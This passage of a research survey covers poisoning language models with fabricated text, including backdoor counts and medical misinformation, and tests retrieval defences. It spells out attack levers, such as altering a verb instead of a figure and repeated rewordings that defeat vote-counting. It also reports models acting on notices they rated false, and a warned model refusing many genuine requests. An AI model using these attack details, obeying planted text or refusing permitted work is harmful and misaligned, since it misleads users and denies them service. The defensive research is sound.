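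Tian and Rizoiu repeated the test with real misinformation. During Australia's bushfires in January 2020, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had reported legal action against 183 people for various fire offences, 24 of whom faced charges over deliberately lit fires.

The researchers trained a small Qwen model on 100 passages from the posts, which made up 1.76% of the training text. The appendix lists the model as Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the main text calls it Qwen3.5. They trained other copies on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text. Each copy then answered 12 requests for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. The researchers ran the procedure three times.

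Models trained on the false posts produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with three of 36 for models trained on the corrected posts and one of 36 for those trained on neutral text. Ten of the 12 requests did not mention arson, and 13 of the 15 claims came in answers to those ten. The three training runs on the false posts produced two, five and eight claims in 12 answers each.

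Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the number of people arrested as 183. Others gave it as 13 or 133. A developer who searched the answers for "183" would have missed the other eight.

In a follow-up, Tian and Rizoiu wrote their own passages, varying the number and wording separately, and collected 12 answers for each combination.

| Number in the training text | Wording in the training text | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
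|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charged over alleged deliberate fires | 0% | 0% |
| 24 | Arrested for arson | 58.3% | 0% |
| 183 | Charged over alleged deliberate fires | 0% | 41.7% |
| 183 | Arrested for arson | 66.7% | 41.7% |

The model learned the false story from the wording, even when the number was right. A forger could have more effect by changing the verb in an article than by changing the figure, and a check of dates and numbers would miss the changed verb.

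After training on 25 false passages, a small model asserted arson arrests in six of 12 answers. Twenty-five is far fewer than Slocum and colleagues' 2,000 documents, but the result comes from only one run. The model probably knew almost nothing about these police figures, so the passages had little existing knowledge to override, and they still made up 0.44% of a very short training run.

### Vaccine misinformation in a large corpus

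In all these experiments, false text made up a much larger share of the training data than an attacker could expect to achieve on the open web. The share was about 35% for the smaller Qwen models in the capitals game. Alber, Yang and colleagues tested a much smaller share in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025). They replaced part of the Pile, an open training dataset, with medical misinformation and trained models on the result.

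According to TechSpot, the researchers chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and had GPT-3.5 write the false articles. They first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of the three fields with these articles. The resulting models made more false statements about the targeted topics and produced more harmful content on other medical subjects.

The team then reduced the share of false text. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the result for vaccines. When the researchers replaced one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%, with 2,000 false articles that cost $5 to generate, harmful content rose by 4.8%. The result is worrying given the low cost, but it hardly supports the headline's claim that the whole model "becomes compromised".

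The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical tests. Those tests cover many subjects and may contain too few questions about the planted claims to reveal the errors. According to TechSpot, neither changes to the prompt nor instruction tuning repaired the damage.

Alber and colleagues' 2,000 articles and Slocum and colleagues' documents were both about 500 tokens long, but the similarity is a coincidence. Alber and colleagues measured a small rise in harmful statements about medicine when false text made up 0.001% of the training text. Slocum and colleagues looked for the point at which a model adopts one particular claim, and false text made up about half of their training text.

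### Why 250 documents is not the answer

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in a model with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. The number needed stayed about the same as they increased the size of the model and the amount of clean text, so they concluded that an attacker needs a roughly fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of the data.

Clean text usually contradicts a false fact, and a larger corpus contradicts it more often, whereas no clean text contradicts a trigger phrase.

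Suppose the true answer to a question appears once in every billion tokens. Souly and colleagues' smallest model trained on about 12 billion tokens and their largest on 260 billion, so the true answer would appear 12 times for the smallest and 260 times for the largest. With 250 false documents, the counting rule gives:

smallest model: ΔLL = log(12/250) = −3.0

largest model: ΔLL = log(260/250) = +0.04

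The same 250 documents would easily outweigh the competing documents in the small corpus and narrowly fail to in the large one. A backdoor has no competing documents in either corpus. By this reasoning, a false claim about an obscure village with only three web pages about it would behave more like a backdoor than a false claim about Paris would. No experiment has tested this directly.

Souly and colleagues describe their backdoors as a narrow subset and leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data. They did not test whether the backdoors planted in pretraining survive instruction and safety tuning. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the one backdoor they tracked.

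The same question affects an estimate by Alber and colleagues, quoted by TechSpot, that an attack on LLaMA 2 would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. LLaMA 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens. The estimate multiplies both 2,000 articles and 100 billion tokens by 20, which keeps the share of false text constant. If the absolute number of articles mattered instead, 2,000 might be enough. Nobody has measured which assumption is closer to the truth for false facts.

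### Human authors and single articles

None of these studies compares false training documents written by people with those written by machines. Language models wrote the documents used by Slocum and colleagues and by Alber and colleagues. People wrote the bushfire posts, but Tian and Rizoiu did not test machine-written posts making the same claim. A fair comparison would need equal numbers of human-written and machine-written documents about the same false claims.

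Whether a person or a program writes the false documents probably makes only a small difference. Slocum and colleagues found that realism and apparent credibility mattered little, and that documents worked best when they were consistent and direct. Both people and programs can write such documents. Programs have the advantage when variety matters, because they can easily produce many formats.

The effect of one fake article in full-scale pretraining is also unknown. The bushfire test used at least 25 passages in a short run, and Slocum and colleagues used at least 500 documents. All these experiments also put the false text directly into the training data, so it did not have to pass through the crawling and filtering that Graf and colleagues studied.

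A single article would be a tiny part of a corpus of trillions of tokens, and models fail to recall many of the articles they train on. Many fake articles may therefore have no effect that a user would notice. But a model may train on many copies of one article, and if the article is about an invented person, no true text will contradict it. To measure the effect directly, a developer would have to pretrain the same large model twice, with and without the article, and ask both versions about the article's subject.

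## Defences tested against fabricated articles

Researchers have tested defences mostly on systems that search, where an operator can still discard or outvote a false passage before the model answers. For training text, the nearest equivalents are Carlini and colleagues' proposals to copy Wikipedia articles into snapshots in random order and to add a waiting period. Nearly all retrieved text is genuine on an ordinary day, so a defence that rejects too much of it may do more harm than an occasional attack. Several studies did not measure this harm.

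### Detecting machine-written passages

In *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, Yikang Pan and colleagues tested three defences against their own fakes. The first was a detector, a RoBERTa model trained to tell GPT-3.5's passages from human ones. They took the top ten passages for each of their 1,500 Wikipedia questions and used 12,000 for training and 3,000 for testing. The scores below are AUROC, the percentage chance that the detector rates a random fake as more likely to be machine-written than a random real passage, so guessing would score 50.

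| Fakes | Detector trained on similar fakes | Detector trained on other machine text |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting articles | 99.7 | 64.8 |
| Minimal revisions | 91.4 | 50.7 |
| Repetitions | 99.8 | 52.6 |

The other machine text was Wikipedia-style passages by GPT-3, which the team chose to match the fakes in genre, topic and length. Even so, the detector did little better than chance. A defender would need a good supply of text from the attacker's model and method to get the scores in the first column.

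A detector of this kind also tests whether a model wrote the text, which is a poor guide to whether the text is true. It is not designed to flag falsehoods written by a person, and it will reject accurate text that a model helped to write. Minimal revisions were probably the hardest to spot because most of their words came from a real article. The detector in the 2021 study of rewritten passages likewise had the most trouble with the fakes written by hired workers. *RAGSentinel* (2026) objects more generally that attackers design documents to look relevant, fluent and plausible, so a defence that checks only surface features relies on features the attacker controls.

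A detector that wrongly flagged just 1% of the 21 million real passages in the corpus would discard about 210,000 of them to catch about 2,300 minimal revisions. The study reports how well the detector separated the two kinds of text, but not how many answers it would have kept correct or made wrong.

### Warning the reader, or asking several

The second defence was a sentence in GPT-3.5's instructions warning that a small portion of the passages might be designed to mislead it. The third was a vote in which five readers each answered from a different set of ten passages, and the system returned the most common answer. The table gives exact-match (EM) scores with the learned retriever.

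| Fakes added | No defence | Warning | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.13 | not reported | not reported |
| Supporting articles | 30.07 | 32.53 | 33.33 |
| Minimal revisions | 27.33 | 25.47 | 30.67 |
| Repetitions | 23.67 | 23.67 | 29.00 |

The warning helped with one kind of fake, hurt with another and made no difference to the third. These changes may be mostly chance, because the scores with the warning appear to come from 300 questions and those without it from all 1,500. Newer models respond better to such instructions. In Zhurekbay and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 was much harder to fool when asked to evaluate passages critically. The warnings about intent in *The Facade of Truth* also helped GPT-5, though nobody tested those warnings on true claims.

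Voting raised the scores by 11% to 23%, recovering between a third and a half of the points lost to the fake articles, relative to the clean score of 37.13. The comparison slightly favours voting, because the five readers received 50 passages in total, while the undefended scores match those of GPT-3.5 with ten. Voting also takes five model calls instead of one, and Yikang Pan and colleagues warn that the cost per question grows in proportion to the number of passages.

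An example shows when voting still gives the right answer despite fake passages. Suppose a system retrieves ten passages for "Where was Super Bowl 50 played?" and a separate reader answers from each one. A reader abstains if its passage does not give the place. The other true passages name Levi's Stadium, and the fakes all name Soldier Field.

| True passages that give the place | Fakes | Passages that do not give it | Winner |
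|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 0 | Levi's Stadium, 7 to 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | Levi's Stadium, 4 to 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | Soldier Field, 3 to 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | Soldier Field, 6 to 4 |

In the third row, fakes make up less than a third of the passages but still determine the answer, because so little of the true text addresses the question. This is likely to be the case for an obscure village. In the fourth row, the attacker has written more fake passages.

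Giving each reader more text makes the vote easier to corrupt. If five readers had two passages each, the three fakes in the first row could reach three different readers. If those three readers all answered from the fake instead of the true passage, Soldier Field would win 3 to 2.

Retrieving more passages for a single reader did not work as a defence. When Yikang Pan and colleagues varied the number of passages, the fakes did about as much damage with more passages as with fewer, and sometimes did more. Readers tend to rely on a few highly relevant passages however many they receive. A longer list also includes more fakes. With the learned retriever, at least one supporting article appeared in the top ten for 50% of the Wikipedia questions and in the top hundred for 82%.

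### Asking the question in other words

An attacker who falsifies the birthplace in Barack Obama's article will probably overlook his mother's article, which also gives it. Weller, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Against Disinformation Attacks in Open-Domain Question Answering*, used this redundancy as a defence. They asked GPT-3 for ten "wildly diverse" questions with the same answer as the original question, and searched Wikipedia again with each.

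The new questions need not be exact paraphrases. For "In which year did Picasso die?", GPT-3 generated a question about his age at death, which has a different answer. This does little harm because the reader still answers the original question and uses the new ones only to find passages.

The system then keeps its first answer if more than five of the passages retrieved for the original question contain it. Otherwise, it takes a majority vote among the answers from the new searches, counting only those that pass the same test.

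The attack in this study was harsher than corpus pollution because it overwrote correct answers. For each question, the researchers took up to 100 of the retrieved Wikipedia articles and replaced every mention of the right answer with another answer of the same type. They kept only questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack, so every undefended score would be 100 without it. The table gives exact-match (EM) scores with Fusion-in-Decoder as the reader.

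| Articles altered | Natural Questions, undefended | Natural Questions, defended | TriviaQA, undefended | TriviaQA, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1 | 63.9 | 87.0 | 90.8 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 29.7 | 61.7 | 71.1 |
| 10 | 9.3 | 18.5 | 49.4 | 62.8 |
| 100 | 2.6 | 9.1 | 13.8 | 33.2 |

The defence helped at every level, but a single altered article still made the defended system lose more than a third of its correct answers on Natural Questions. Accuracy fell less on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, because more passages contained the answers to begin with.

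The counting rule seems to matter more than the extra searches when the attack is small. With one altered article, the rule scored slightly higher on Natural Questions with the original passages (65.3) than with the new ones. A plain majority vote over the new searches scored 49.4, no better than using no defence. The new passages helped much only when the attacker had altered most of the original ones.

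Sometimes rewording the question only changed the order of the results. Ed Stafford was the first person known to have walked the length of the Amazon. The attack changed the river's name to "Panthers River" in the article about him, and the system repeated the false name. A simpler question about which river Stafford crossed in 2010 moved an article about the expedition to the top, and the system answered "Amazon". Both articles were among the first three results for both questions.

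Weller and colleagues acknowledge that the method will work less well for subjects that few articles mention. An attacker who knows how the method works could also defeat it with ten rewordings of the same false claim, because a false answer passes the counting test once more than five passages contain it.

The researchers estimate that generating the new questions costs about $0.0002. Running the search and the reader up to ten more times costs more, though even one new question helped. The undefended system scored 100 on clean text in this test, so the defence could not improve accuracy there and might have reduced it. The published scores start with one altered article, so any loss on clean text is unknown.

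### A vote with a guarantee

A defence that stops today's fakes may fail against an attacker who has studied it. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, therefore looked for questions on which no fake could succeed, whatever its content. Their system, RobustRAG, has the model answer from each passage separately, then combines the answers in a way that limits each passage's influence.

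For multiple-choice questions, it takes a majority vote. Suppose an attacker can place k′ fakes among the retrieved passages. Let v₁ be the number of votes for the leading answer among the passages the attacker has not touched, and v₂ the number for the runner-up. The result is certain to stand if:

v₁ − v₂ > k′

Each fake can add only one vote to the runner-up, so k′ fakes cannot close a gap larger than k′. In the Super Bowl example, the gap is large enough in the second row (4 − 0 is more than 3) but not in the third (2 − 0 is less than 3).

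Free-text answers are harder to count because two answers can agree but be worded differently, such as "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each separate answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and drops the rare ones. The model then answers the question from the remaining keywords, without the passages. A second version adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word when it reads each passage separately. No probability can exceed 1, which also limits the effect of one fake passage.

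The next table shows results for the keyword version with Llama-2-7B and ten passages from Google. In the attack rows, one of the ten passages is fake. Each figure is a percentage of the 100 questions in a set. The RealtimeQA questions are about recent news.

| | RealtimeQA, undefended | RealtimeQA, defended | Natural Questions, undefended | Natural Questions, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, no attack | 61 | 64 | 57 | 56 |
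| Right, PoisonedRAG attack | 9 | 64 | 33 | 55 |
| Attacker's answer, PoisonedRAG attack | 76 | 11 | 38 | 9 |
| Guaranteed right against any single fake | 0 | 34 | 0 | 31 |

RobustRAG barely reduced accuracy on short answers, but it did more harm to long ones. When Mistral-7B wrote biographies, the keyword version lowered their quality score from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100, and the version that adds probabilities lowered it to 71.2. RobustRAG also took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long per question.

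The guarantee covers about a third of the short-answer questions, and a user cannot tell which ones. Xiang and colleagues need the right answer and the untouched passages to certify a question, so they can certify results in laboratory tests but not live replies. The guarantee is also conservative, since the defended system answered far more questions correctly against the actual PoisonedRAG fakes than the guarantee covered.

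The assumption that useful true passages outnumber the fakes matters more for encyclopedias. Xiang and colleagues argue that without this majority, even a person could not answer from the passages alone. The guarantee falls to zero when five of the ten passages are fake. They consider one fake in ten realistic for web search, where an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. But websites copy Wikipedia, so one false edit could appear in several of the ten passages.

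The keyword threshold is also weaker on subjects with little coverage. When all ten passages yield an answer, a keyword must appear in at least two of them to be kept. With fewer answers the threshold falls, reaching one when there are five or fewer, so a single fabricated article can put its false name on the final list.

### Questions with more than one right answer

Voting can suppress correct answers when a question has several. Wang and colleagues, whose test includes the two Michael Jordans with different birth years, proposed a debate instead. Their system, MADAM-RAG, gives each document to a separate copy of the model. Another copy summarises the answers and explains which seem sound. The copies that read the documents then see that summary and may revise their answers, for up to three rounds.

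Giving each passage its own debater keeps a single true document from getting lost among many others. If a professor appears in only one passage, a debater argues from that passage alone, and the summary can explain that the two birth years belong to different people.

The table compares the debate with an ordinary system that reads all the documents together. FaithEval contains planted contradictions with one right answer, while AmbigDocs has several right answers and no planted falsehoods. RAMDocs, which Wang and colleagues created, combines several right answers with planted falsehoods and irrelevant text. A reply counts as correct only if it includes every right answer and no false one.

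| Model and method | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.3-70B, ordinary | 27.3 | 54.2 | 32.6 |
| Llama3.3-70B, debate | 43.1 | 58.2 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, ordinary | 38.5 | 41.2 | 20.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, debate | 57.7 | 52.7 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ordinary | 21.0 | 51.5 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, debate | 38.5 | 63.0 | 28.0 |

AmbigDocs is the closest of these datasets to clean data, and the debate improved scores on it. Astute RAG, a rival method, sorts documents into groups that agree and answers from the most reliable group. It beat the ordinary system on FaithEval with all three models, but with GPT-4o-mini its score fell to 15.0 on AmbigDocs. A defence that always looks for a single answer will discard legitimate disagreement between documents along with false claims.

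The gains on RAMDocs were small, between 1.8 and 5.8 points. In another test, each question had two right answers with one document for each, and Wang and colleagues added up to three false documents. The debate's score fell as they added more, but it stayed above the other methods' scores. Debate can also take about 20 calls to the model for one question when there are five or six documents and three rounds.

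### Weighting passages by their source

Several recent systems try to take into account where a claim appears. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds a source reliability score to the usual relevance score. In a collection of 120 health documents, this reduced the retrieval of planted falsehoods and made the results more precise. The paper limits its claim to cases where labels for the type of source show which documents are unreliable.

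*ReliableRAG* (2026) gives each document a credibility score. To test this, a language model wrote three fake documents per question, all supporting the same wrong answer. In the ideal version of the test, every Wikipedia passage scored 10 and every fake scored 1. The paper rightly presents this as an upper bound, because a fake inserted into Wikipedia would also score 10. In the more realistic version, a model assigned the scores after seeing the documents, which brings back the problem of judging a text by features its author controls.

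Search rank is another possible signal. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) uses rank or other reliability information to select documents and proves that its method withstands a limited attack under certain assumptions. Xiang and colleagues had avoided relying on rank or dates because attackers can manipulate both. Rank is a particularly poor signal for fabricated encyclopedia articles because they benefit from the encyclopedia's prominence.

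Some commercial assistants may already filter by source. OpenAI's Deep Research hardly ever cited user-written pages in the Cornell Tech count. The count treated Wikipedia as user-written, though, and a system that avoided all such pages would lose the accurate articles too. Filtering by a score for each edit, such as Wikimedia Enterprise's estimate of how likely the edit is to be reverted, would be more selective, but the score is only a rough guide.

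Ranking cannot help against a fabricated article when the corpus contains no better document to rank above it. *RAGuard* (2026), a layered defence against false facts, explicitly assumes that the correct document is in the corpus.

### Models that doubt a claim and act on it

An agent can recognise that a text is suspicious and still follow it. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with 196 false notices on subjects such as payments, passwords and changed schedules, each paired with a genuine notice from the same fictional organisation. Five models rated each notice's credibility from 1 to 7. A user then asked the models to act on the notice, and they had simulated tools for tasks such as making payments and sending messages.

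The first column of figures below counts only false notices that the model had rated 3 or lower. The other columns cover all notices, with and without a simple warning about misinformation.

| Model | Acted on false notices it distrusted | Acted on false notices | The same, after a warning | Acted on genuine notices | The same, after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | 75% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
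| Gemma-2-9B | 73% | 83% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 67% | 72% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 27% | 29% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

Gemini-3.6-Flash became much safer after the warning, but it also stopped carrying out nearly half of the genuine requests it had handled before. A study that counted only harmful actions would have missed that loss. Without a warning, it refused every false request for money or passwords but acted on 48% of the false notices about schedules and procedures, which it had given an average rating of 1.7. Its refusals evidently depended more on familiar signs of a scam than on the doubts reflected in its ratings.

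Some of this compliance came from the user's request. When the user only forwarded the notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, harmful actions fell to 54% of their earlier level, and legitimate ones fell about as much. The notices are also not encyclopedia articles, and the model could not check some of them. Still, the results are a reason to distrust a defence if the only evidence for it is that a model labels false text correctly.

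Asking for a rating was itself a mild defence. When Kanaan and colleagues removed it, harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average.

Further training worked better than warnings in some conditions. The researchers trained two of the models on 249 false notices paired with refusals and 249 genuine ones paired with the correct action, then tested them on 204 real scams and false claims. Llama's rate of harmful actions fell from 77.5% to 27.3%, and its rate of correct actions on genuine requests stayed at about 97%. Gemma-2-9B's rate of harmful actions fell from 86.8% to 15.5%, but its rate of correct actions also fell, from 97.5% to 83.9%. The protection was much weaker when the models did not rate the text first. Without that step, Llama acted on 70.9% of the attacks, and its results varied widely between training runs.

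### Refusing to write fakes, and the cost of checking them

Model developers can also try to stop models from writing fakes. Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, collected false claims from eight regions and asked models in eight languages to write articles stating them as fact. They then tested Llama Guard 3, a program that screens requests before they reach a model. It flagged 42.6% of the English requests as unsafe but only 9.1% of those in Igbo, a Nigerian language. Many false claims, such as one about employment under a particular president, fitted none of its categories of harm.

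Looking up facts before writing reduced the number of false articles by up to 53%. The reduction varied widely between languages and regions because reliable sources are unevenly available. Wikipedias in small languages would presumably benefit least.

Refusals also depend on how the attacker asks. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write false articles in seven ways. The models complied with 32% of direct requests to invent an article, and with 70% of requests that used the prompting method from Yikang Pan and colleagues' study. Even when models refuse, a person can still falsify an article by hand, for example by changing a date.

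The remaining defence is fact-checking, which the same study tested by giving the finished articles to Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search. Writing an article cost 1.45 cents on average and checking it cost 17.86 cents, about 12 times as much. For the cheapest writing model, checking cost 169 times as much as writing. At the average rate, checking ten full articles before answering one question would cost about $1.80, although short passages should be cheaper to check.

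The check also works least well on altered copies of real articles, the kind of fake that suits an encyclopedia. When models used PoisonedRAG's method to invent articles, the checker found support for just 9.5% of the claims. When they used it to alter real articles, the figure was 82.7%, only 13.6 points lower than for the originals. An altered article keeps its real names, institutions and most of its true statements, so a fact-checker who samples a few sentences will probably find them correct. An operator who rejects every article with an unsupported claim would reject many genuine articles, because the checker could not confirm every claim in the originals.
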